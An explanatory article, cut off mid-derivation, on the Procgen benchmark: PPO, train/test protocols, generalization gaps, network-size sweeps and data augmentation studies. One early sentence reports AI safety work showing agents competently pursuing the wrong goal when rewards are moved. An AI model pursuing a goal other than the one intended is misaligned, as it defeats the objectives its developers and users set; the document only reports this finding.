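# Procgen in reinforcement-learning generalization research

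## Procgen, its levels and its two test protocols

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games for training and testing reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. OpenAI released it in December 2019. An algorithm generates every level (the name is short for "procedural generation"), so experimenters can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. In the release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI asked whether agents with high scores on older games had learned a skill or had roughly memorized particular runs of play.

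Machine-learning researchers have since used Procgen mainly to measure how much worse agents do on new levels and to test remedies. AI safety researchers moved the rewards in the same games and showed that agents could competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Reinforcement learning and PPO

At each time step in a reinforcement-learning problem, an agent receives an observation from its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from a starting state until the game ends or time runs out, and the return is the total reward over an episode. *A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of crossing a frozen lake of sixteen squares. The agent has four possible moves, and falling into a hole ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent isn't told which individual moves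 helped it get there.

The policy is the rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s, and training adjusts it to maximize the expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial, gives the intuition as "cash now is better than cash later". Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite. The usual Procgen setting is γ = 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

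Two more quantities come up throughout the Procgen literature. The value function V(s) is the agent's estimate of its future return from state s if it keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is the difference between the action's expected return and the state's value. It is written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose an agent stands in front of a saw in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which reaching the coin gives a reward of 10. If the agent reaches the coin from here six times in ten, the state's value is about 6, ignoring discounting. If jumping now would raise that to eight times in ten, jumping has an advantage of +2, and walking into the saw has an advantage of −6.

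Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the others. The difficulty is how far to go. Experience is expensive to collect, so one would like to take many gradient steps on each batch, but with the plain objective this often produces destructively large changes to the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a fix called PPO, which became the standard baseline on Procgen. It tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent took it:

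$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

and maximizes the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho\,A(s,a),\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

The formula is easier to read separately for good and bad actions. Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action had probability 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so this sample gives no incentive to raise the probability further. If its advantage is negative, the objective improves only until the probability has dropped to 0.24. The minimum matters when updates have moved the probability in the wrong direction. If a bad action's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the objective includes the full penalty.

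Clipping matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that the initial random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

With Procgen's settings for the easier version of the games, each PPO update starts by running the current policy for 256 steps in each of 64 parallel copies of the game, which gives 16,384 steps of experience. For each step, the algorithm computes the value function's one-step error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. It estimates the advantage by adding up these errors from that step onward, with shrinking weights. It then makes three passes over the data, with eight minibatches in each pass. The full objective is the clipped term, minus the squared error of the value estimates, plus a small bonus for entropy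 (randomness in the policy) to keep the agent exploring. It includes both policy and value terms because a single network often produces both the policy and the value estimates. After the update, the algorithm discards the data and the agent plays again. A run of 25 million steps contains about 1,500 updates.

### Memorizing Atari

Before Procgen, the usual benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game. Almost all of these games are deterministic, meaning that play starts from one fixed state and the same button presses always lead to the same result.

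In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits determinism by repeating the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally trying a random deviation to find a better one. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 against 673, but in Freeway only 1.1 against 32.2. The paper then introduced "sticky actions", which made the emulator repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25 at every step. With sticky actions, the Brute's Asterix score fell to 308, while DQN's fell to 3,123.

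If anything, this suggests that DQN was reacting to the screen, not memorizing. But it also means that an agent could get a high Atari score by learning only a list of button presses. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Procgen, pointed out that coping with sticky actions is a fairly weak test because the agent still meets nearly the same states over and over.

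More recent evidence supports them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier, such as stopping the cars in Freeway. Agents trained with IMPALA, which held up best among the deep algorithms compared, lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15 games, while human players improved on 13. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle, and it plays worse when the opponent stands still.

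Cobbe and colleagues also recreated the Atari setup in Procgen by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels per game. Finishing a level led to the next, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the sequence at test time showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### The games and their levels

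Every observation in Procgen is a 64 × 64 pixel colour image, and every game has the same 15 actions, so one training program works for all of them. The actions are button combinations, and many are redundant in any particular game. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counted 4 to 11 actions with distinct effects, depending on the game. The creators designed the standard versions of the games to need little or no memory, and their baseline agent uses only the current frame.

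Procgen generates each level from an integer called the seed. The seed determines the layout, the artwork and background, where objects start and when enemies appear. The game is otherwise deterministic, and the seed determines even the behavior of the apparently random enemies in the maze game Chaser. The experimenter chooses the levels by setting a starting seed and a count, where a count of zero means unlimited levels. For example, a starting seed of 0 and a count of 200 always give the same 200 levels, with seeds 0 to 199.

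Each game has an easy and a hard mode. The mode changes the distribution that levels come from, so an agent in hard mode will still encounter some easy levels. Easy mode is meant to save computing power and needs about an eighth as much as hard mode.

Later experiments return most often to six of the games:

- CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right, avoiding saws, pacing enemies and chasms.
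- In Maze, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese in a maze of anywhere from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells.
- In Heist, the player moves through a maze collecting coloured keys, opens the locks of matching colours and steals the gem behind them.
- In BigFish, a small fish grows by eating fish smaller than itself and dies if it touches a larger one, with a large reward for outgrowing all the rest.
- StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter whose enemies aim straight at the player.
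- In Ninja, the player jumps between narrow ledges, avoiding bombs or clearing them with throwing stars, to reach a mushroom at the end.

The other ten are BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper, Leaper, Miner and Plunder. Several imitate old arcade games. Leaper, for example, is much like Frogger.

According to the package documentation, OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, a bug in Jumper starts the player on top of an obstacle or the goal in about 7% of levels. The episode then ends after one action, nearly always with no reward, so a perfect agent would average around 9.3 instead of the nominal 10. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of levels in each game were solvable, which looks too high for Jumper at least. OpenAI left the Jumper bug and other known bugs in place so that new results stay comparable with published ones.

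### The two protocols

Procgen's creators set out two ways of using the games, and which one a paper follows determines what its scores mean.

| | Sample efficiency | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Full distribution | Fixed set: 200 (easy) or 500 (hard) |
| Test levels | Full distribution | Unseen levels from the same generator |
| Usual training length | 25 million steps (easy) or 200 million (hard) | 25 million steps (easy) or 200 million (hard) |
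| What the score measures | Return reached for a given amount of play | How well learning from a few levels carries over to new ones |

Under the sample-efficiency protocol, the agent almost never plays the same level twice, so its training score already measures performance on new levels, and there is almost no gap between training and test scores. Under the generalization protocol, the agent replays the same few hundred levels throughout training and can memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize near that number, and their baseline agents overfitted heavily at that size in most games.

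The training lengths are partly a matter of convenience. Cobbe and colleagues call 200 million steps arbitrary but in line with Atari practice. One hard-mode run takes roughly 24 GPU hours plus 60 CPU hours, and an easy-mode run takes about 3 GPU hours. Running all 16 games with one random seed therefore takes about 384 GPU hours in hard mode and 48 in easy mode, which makes easy mode attractive.

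Both versions are still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the easy-mode protocol, training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on an unlimited stream from seed 200 upward. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard levels. Test levels vary a little more between papers. The original protocol tests on the full distribution, which includes the training levels, though they rarely come up because there are so many possible seeds. Keshari used a fixed set of 100 held-out levels starting at seed 1000.

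### The generalization gap

The standard formal model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for how states change in response to actions, and a distribution over starting states. A single Procgen level is one such process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a whole game as a contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of decision processes, one for each value of a context c, with a probability distribution p(c) over contexts. The idea dates from 2015, and more recent work such as *DiscoGen* (2026) also applies it to procedurally generated environments. In Procgen, c is the seed, which stays the same throughout an episode and can change between episodes. The agent sees the resulting images but not the seed.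 During training, p(c) is uniform over the 200 or 500 training seeds, and at test time it is uniform over all seeds.

Write J(π, C) for the average return of policy π when the seeds come from the set C. The generalization gap is then

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

A large positive gap means the agent's skill is partly specific to the levels it trained on. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because a policy that acts at random also has one. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test return.

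The same generator produces the training and test levels, so a held-out level differs from the training levels only in the way that they differ from each other. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, calls this kind of generalization within-distribution, as opposed to out-of-distribution generalization, where the process that produces the data changes between training and testing. The protocol therefore tests whether what an agent learned from a sample of levels holds for the population they came from. Any regularity built into the generator appears in both training and test levels. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far right of every training and test level, so a policy that runs right and ignores the coin is not penalized on held-out levels.

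### Normalized return

Raw returns are on very different scales. The most an agent can get in Maze is 10, while a near-perfect easy-mode StarPilot agent gets about 64. To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R as

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

with fixed constants for each game and mode, and then take the mean over all 16 games. These are the constants for the six games above and for Miner, in which a robot digs for diamonds:

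| Game | Easy: min | Easy: max | Hard: min | Hard: max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Maze | 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| BigFish | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 64 | 1.5 | 35 |
| Ninja | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 20 |

The minimum is the score of a policy trained with its observations masked out. In CoinRun, this is half of the maximum. The method for setting the maximum varies by game. In 11 games, the highest possible reward follows from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, the creators generated many levels and averaged the highest reward an agent could collect in each. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical ceiling, so the creators used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps with eight times the usual batch size, which they judged to be very close to optimal.

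A normalized score of zero corresponds to the return of a trained blind agent, which usually does better than chance. In easy-mode CoinRun, Keshari measured an average return of 3.28 for a policy that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability. Its normalized score is (3.28 − 5) / 5, or about −0.34.

In Miner's easy mode, for example, Keshari's PPO agents averaged 5.93 on held-out levels after a short training run of 8 million steps on 200 levels. Their normalized return is (5.93 − 1.5) / (13 − 1.5) = 4.43 / 11.5, or about 0.39. If the same agents hypothetically averaged 8.23 on their training levels, their normalized training return would be about 0.59, and the gap would be 2.30 raw points, or 0.20 after normalization. The minimum drops out of the subtraction, so a normalized gap is the raw gap divided by the game's range. The same 2.30 points would be a normalized gap of 0.46 in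 CoinRun but only about 0.04 in StarPilot.

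## Experiments that vary the number of training levels and the size of the network

A generalization gap measured at 200 or 500 training levels is one point on a curve. Experimenters measure other points by training the same agent on larger and larger sets of levels, or by keeping the levels fixed and changing the network. These experiments follow the pattern of one on CoinRun, published a year before Procgen.

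### CoinRun in 2018

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained nine agents on CoinRun with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a random seed every episode and played about 2 million different levels. The team ran the experiment five times with new training sets and scored each agent on 10,000 episodes, with no further learning at test time. This version of CoinRun painted the player's velocity into a corner of the image, which made it considerably easier than the later Procgen version.

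Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often. At roughly 130 steps an episode, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times.

The team compared two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to produce one map of features (a channel) per filter. Nature-CNN, a common choice for Atari, has three convolutional layers. The other network comes from a distributed training system called IMPALA and shares its name. It has 15 layers, with shortcuts that carry some layers' inputs past them. These are the percentages of levels the agents solved, with gaps calculated before rounding:

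| Training levels | Nature-CNN: train | Nature-CNN: new | Gap | IMPALA: train | IMPALA: new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
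| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

IMPALA and Nature-CNN performed equally well when trained on 100 levels. From 500 levels upward IMPALA did much better, and an IMPALA agent trained on 500 levels beat a Nature-CNN agent trained on 4,000. Nature-CNN has more filters per layer, so width can't explain IMPALA's advantage. IMPALA's greater depth probably does, though the networks also differ in their shortcut connections.

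The gap between training and test scores also shrank for different reasons in the two networks. IMPALA's training score hardly changed, so its gap shrank because the agents got better at new levels. Nature-CNN's training score fell by ten points between 100 and 16,000 levels, which accounts for about a third of the reduction in its gap. That reduction therefore overstates how much the smaller network improved on new levels.

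A larger variant, IMPALA-Large, has five residual blocks (pairs of layers with a shortcut) instead of three, and twice the channels. It generalized even better than the original from 500 levels, but the team saw diminishing returns beyond that size. A large network still generalizes poorly when it trains on very few levels. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a version of IMPALA-Large did best of the standard networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels, but it scored 10.0 in training and only about 5.5 on new levels. A blind policy scores 5 in Procgen's version of the game.

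The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also built RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it, and added a memory component called an LSTM to the IMPALA network. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap fell to about one percentage point only with 64,000 training mazes. The team suspected that LSTMs might generalize poorly in this kind of task but left the question open.

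### Regularization on 500 levels

In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, practitioners have long used regularization to reduce overfitting. Reinforcement-learning researchers had mostly not used it, presumably because its benefits can't be seen on a benchmark with no separate test levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried the standard regularization methods on IMPALA agents with 500 CoinRun levels.

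L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, noticeably reduced the generalization gap and worked best with a penalty of 10⁻⁴. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, worked best at a rate of 10% but helped less than L2, even though those agents trained for twice as long. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch, significantly improved performance on new levels. So did a form of cutout, which covers random rectangles of the image with random colours. Combining cutout, batch normalization and L2 was only slightly better than using one of them, so the team suspected that all three address similar causes of poor generalization.

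Adding randomness in either of two ways improved generalization more than any of the regularizers had. In one set of runs, a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice, and in another, a larger entropy bonus in PPO kept the policy more random. The comparison isn't quite fair, since these agents trained for 512 million steps and the L2 agents for 256 million. The team also had little success combining randomness with the other methods, for reasons they couldn't identify.

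Varying the number of training levels measures how much of an agent's skill fails to carry over to new levels, but it doesn't identify what the agent overfitted to. New levels differ from training levels in layout, artwork and obstacles all at once, and an agent that had memorized any of these would show a gap in performance between the two. Remedies such as cutout, which hides bits of scenery, and random actions, which knock an agent off its route, suggest that agents may have relied on scenery or memorized routes, but they don't establish it. To find out which feature is responsible, an experimenter would have to change one feature and leave the rest of the level alone.

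### All 16 games, from 100 to 100,000 levels

For the Procgen release, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the sweep on every game in hard mode, training PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. According to OpenAI, agents in every game needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could generalize to new levels.

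When agents train on the usual 500 levels, a large gap between their training and test scores is due partly to the number of levels and partly to the algorithm. The same agent might show almost no gap if it trained on 10,000 levels. In some games, though, the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents played badly on both the training and test levels.

In many Procgen games in the sweep, once the training set passed a certain size, agents did better on their training levels when they had more of them. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in supervised learning, where performance on the training data falls as the training set grows because there is more to fit. Nature-CNN's scores in the CoinRun table mostly follow the usual pattern.

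The same team had already seen this in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with coins scattered over a large level. Average training return there fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600 and 16.0 with unlimited levels. Return on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9.

Their explanation is an "implicit curriculum". A reinforcement-learning agent has to collect its own data, and in a game that gives a reward only at the end, it gets nothing from levels it never finishes. Its first rewards come from the easy levels. If there are only a few of these, the agent can learn a separate routine for each, and those routines help little on other levels. With thousands of levels, learning separate routines increases its reward slowly, and the agent gains more from a skill that works on many levels, such as timing a jump over a saw. That skill gets it further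 into the harder levels, where it starts to find rewards and learn from them. The agent ends up learning from the levels roughly in order of difficulty, even though nobody has arranged them that way.

This is plausible, and the team has some evidence for the part about exploration. In each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze, Heist and Ninja, they picked one difficult level by hand and trained PPO on that level alone. A random player would almost never reach a reward there, and after 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight games. This suggests that PPO can fail to learn hard levels when it trains only on them. It is less certain that skills from easy levels make the hard ones learnable. One could test that by removing the easy levels from a large training set and checking whether the training return dropped.

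### One fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels in easy mode, an extreme case of a small training set. Agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, and because every failure sent them back to level 1, most of their experience came from the earliest levels. They got better at the sequence but learned almost nothing that transferred.

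Because the opening never changed, the agents could raise their score by memorizing which moves to make at which point, so they had little reason to learn anything more general. A difficult level early in the sequence would also have blocked everything after it, so the agents could not have learned skills on easier levels first.

The experiment is a good warning about benchmarks that present levels in a fixed order. It doesn't establish how much harm the fixed order does, because the agents also had only 20 levels to learn from. A control group playing the same levels in random order would have separated the two effects.

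### Wider networks

Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to compare four networks: Nature-CNN, and IMPALA with 1, 2 and 4 times the standard number of channels. When they multiplied the channels by k, they divided the learning rate by √k and changed nothing else. They trained each network once on 500 levels per game and once on the full distribution.

Wider networks did better in both settings, though the improvement was much larger in some games than in others. Nature-CNN, which had solved about 90% of CoinRun levels in the earlier study, "almost completely fails to train" on Procgen as a whole. The team reported the benefit of width as higher return on new levels. They plotted training and test curves for each game but gave no overall figure for the gap between training and test performance.

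They also estimated that multiplying the channels by k multiplies the number of parameters by about k². That holds for the convolutional layers, but 84% of standard IMPALA's parameters are in a single non-convolutional layer near the end. Doubling the width multiplies the total by only 2.3, from 626,256 to 1,441,680.

### Average pooling and sharper images

In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found by accident that this layer contributes little. They were testing a method that deletes weights during training, and the agent still played well after a programming mistake deleted nearly all of the layer's weights and no others.

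The layer is so large because IMPALA flattens the output of its convolutional layers. In the double-width network, that output has 64 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid, so flattening produces 4,096 numbers. Connecting each of them to 256 outputs takes over a million weights. Trumpp and colleagues designed a variant called Impoola that first averages each grid to a single number, an operation called global average pooling. This leaves 64 numbers, which reduces the layer to 16,640 parameters and the whole network to 409,488.

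In easy mode with 200 training levels, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network tested, with 35% fewer parameters. Scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. At double width, the two networks scored similarly on training levels but differed more on new ones, so pooling raised the return on new levels and narrowed the gap between training and new levels. In hard mode, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, Impoola scored higher on both training and new levels.

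This may be partly because averaging discards most of the information about where something is on the screen. To test this, Trumpp and colleagues took images from BigFish and shifted all the fish together by up to eight pixels without moving the background. The relative positions of the fish stayed the same, so a good player would choose roughly the same action. IMPALA's action probabilities changed a lot, while Impoola's changed much less.

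Results from the other games mostly fit the explanation that IMPALA agents overfit to absolute position on the screen. Impoola gained most in games where the view isn't centred on the player. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view is centred, IMPALA did better in easy mode, but Impoola overtook it in hard mode. This comes closer to identifying what IMPALA agents overfit to than any count of training levels does, but it required a separate measurement, which covers only one game.

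Flattening requires more weights as images get larger. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of Procgen that draws the same scenes at any resolution. At four times the standard network width, increasing the resolution from 64 × 64 to 112 × 112 pixels expands IMPALA's big layer from about 2.1 million weights to 6.4 million, while Impoola's stays the same size.

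In easy mode, IMPALA gained little from higher image resolution. Its best normalized score on new levels was 0.527, at 80 × 80. Impoola kept improving up to the highest resolution in the main experiments and reached 0.674, 28% higher than IMPALA's best. Impoola's training score changed only modestly, and the gap between its scores on training levels and new levels fell from about 0.30 at 48 × 48 to 0.23 at 112 × 112. In hard mode, where training scores had more room to rise, IMPALA also benefited from higher resolution.

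The biggest gains came in games with small or distant objects, such as StarPilot, Dodgeball, Maze and Heist. CoinRun and Jumper gained little. Some of the apparent failure to generalize at Procgen's standard resolution may therefore be a failure to make out small objects in a blurry image. Training at 112 × 112 takes about 2.7 times as long, a serious drawback for a benchmark whose appeal is partly that it requires little compute.

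### More frames, and an algorithm other than PPO

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, increased the number of frames given to the network rather than their resolution. They used VSOP, an alternative to PPO that uses dropout for exploration. One variant took the last 8 frames as input and used 3D convolutions, whose filters slide through time as well as across the image. A larger variant took 16 frames and had twice as many channels. All agents trained in easy mode on 200 levels.

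The larger variant raised the mean normalized score on new levels from 0.42 to 0.64. Jesson and Jiang highlight a 37.9% fall in the "optimality gap", from 0.58 to 0.36, but this gap is the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, not the difference between scores on training and new levels. Their results show better return on held-out levels, but the generalization gap is unknown because they reported no training scores. The larger variant also changed the number of frames, the network width, the batch size and the learning rate together, and Jesson and Jiang lacked the computing power to test frames and width separately.

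PPO with 8 frames and 3D convolutions did no better overall and got worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suggested that PPO doesn't collect informative data fast enough to make use of a larger network, which may then memorize repetitive experience. This seems too strong as a claim about network size, because their modified PPO agent had the standard number of channels and the Procgen paper had already found that extra channels help PPO. Their result fits better with that paper's finding that giving PPO four frames instead of one makes little difference in most games.

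### PPO with a million parallel games

In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied why PPO agents often stop improving well short of the best possible return, and whether far more data could help. Their main tests were simulated robotics tasks and Kinetix, a 2D physics world that, like Procgen, generates its tasks by algorithm. They didn't use Procgen itself.

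Each PPO update estimates how to improve the policy from a limited sample of play, so the estimate is noisy. If the policy changes too much on every update, it keeps moving around a good solution without settling. Beukman and colleagues tested this with agents that had stalled on a set of 512 locomotion tasks. When they kept the policy closer to its older versions, learning resumed at once. Agents that had been doing well dropped to the stalled agents' level when their policies were allowed to move further from older versions.

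Running more games in parallel helps in two ways: each update has more data behind it, and the policy moves less for a given amount of play. Their advice is to keep the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and simply use more minibatches. In Kinetix, the usual setup of 2,048 parallel games stalled before 10 billion steps and then got worse. With 1,048,576 games on 128 GPUs, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps. (For speed, this run compromised on the advice and used larger minibatches too.)

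Beukman and colleagues measured performance in Kinetix on tasks drawn at random from the training distribution, as in Procgen's sample-efficiency protocol. More parallel games also helped on a separate set of hand-designed tasks, though those results were noisier. Training did not use a fixed set of tasks, so there was no generalization gap to report. Nearly every parallel game was a different task, so adding games made the data more varied. With 200 Procgen levels, a million parallel games would mean more than 5,000 copies of each level, and it isn't obvious that this would help an agent on levels it hadn't trained on.

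## Trials of data augmentation: RAD and DrAC

In the 2018 CoinRun experiments, agents did better on new levels if researchers covered random patches of the screen with colour during training. This is a form of data augmentation, which means altering the images an agent learns from so that it stops relying on details that don't matter. The idea comes from image recognition. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after cropping, and a network trained on many cropped copies will usually give them all the same label, a property called invariance to cropping.

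Data augmentation is less obviously useful in a game, where mirroring the image turns a correct move to the left into a wrong one. Two papers from 2020 report tests of it on Procgen but differ on whether PPO needs changes to handle altered images.

### RAD

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed the simpler method, RAD, and studied ten ways of altering an image. Five change its geometry: crop takes a random patch, translate puts the whole image at a random place in a larger empty frame, window blacks out everything outside a random rectangle, flip mirrors the image, and rotate turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees. Cutout covers a small patch in black, and cutout-color uses a random colour instead. Grayscale removes colour, color jitter adds noise to the colours, and random convolution passes the image through a network layer with random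 weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves shapes recognizable.

The agent plays the game as usual, but during training RAD alters the images in each minibatch before they reach the network. With PPO, the random details, such as where to crop, vary across the batch but stay the same over time. RAD doesn't change the actions, rewards or training objective, so no extra term compares an image with its altered version. The network has to earn reward from many versions of the same scene, which should push it towards treating them alike.

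This makes RAD easy to add to almost any algorithm. Laskin and colleagues also saw an advantage in optimizing only the task reward, since a second objective might compete with it.

### Three games, three runs

On Procgen, Laskin and colleagues trained PPO for 20 million steps on 100 or 200 easy-mode levels of BigFish, StarPilot and Jumper, with eight of the ten augmentations. These are the average returns on the full distribution of levels, over three runs:

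| Augmentation | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 | StarPilot, 100 | StarPilot, 200 | Jumper, 100 | Jumper, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Cutout-color | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Color jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
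| Grayscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Rotate | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

With 200 levels, crop raised the return in BigFish by 56%, from 4.3 to 6.7, but every other augmentation lowered it. In StarPilot, crop and both kinds of cutout added about four points, while random convolution cut the return almost in half. Augmentation barely changed the return in Jumper, where none of the eight methods beat plain PPO with 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues suggested that Jumper requires agents to cope with new map layouts, which altering the image doesn't teach, and probably requires memory too.

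"Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data" also claimed that RAD with 100 training levels beats PPO with 200 on both BigFish and StarPilot, and so that augmentation can help more than extra levels. This is true only if one picks a different augmentation for each game. Crop beats PPO in BigFish (5.4 against 4.3) but only ties it in StarPilot, at 20.3. Cutout-color beats PPO in StarPilot (22.4 against 20.3) but gets less than half of PPO's score in BigFish. The StarPilot result is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over the three cutout-color runs is 2.1, as large as the difference, and cutout-color is the best of eight candidates.

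Crop may work because it moves everything around on the screen. Laskin and colleagues tested the effects of shifting the image and hiding its edges separately, on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and found that shifting produced most of the benefit while hiding the edges did little. That fits what Trumpp and colleagues later found in BigFish, where the standard IMPALA network's choices changed when all the fish shifted together. An agent trained on randomly shifted images has less opportunity to tie its decisions to absolute positions.

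The ranking of augmentations changed in a modified CoinRun, where agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and then played 1,000 levels with the other themes. Random convolution, color jitter and cutout-color now helped more than crop. The normal Procgen protocol doesn't include this change of distribution, which favours augmentations that alter colour.

### What altered images do to PPO's ratio

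Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that RAD breaks PPO's mathematics. Leaving out the clipping, PPO wants to maximize the average advantage of the new policy's actions. But the actions in its data came from the old policy, so it has to reweight them:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

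If the new policy chooses an action twice as often as the old one did, each sample of that action counts double. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1.

Write f(s) for the altered image. RAD replaces the ratio with

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

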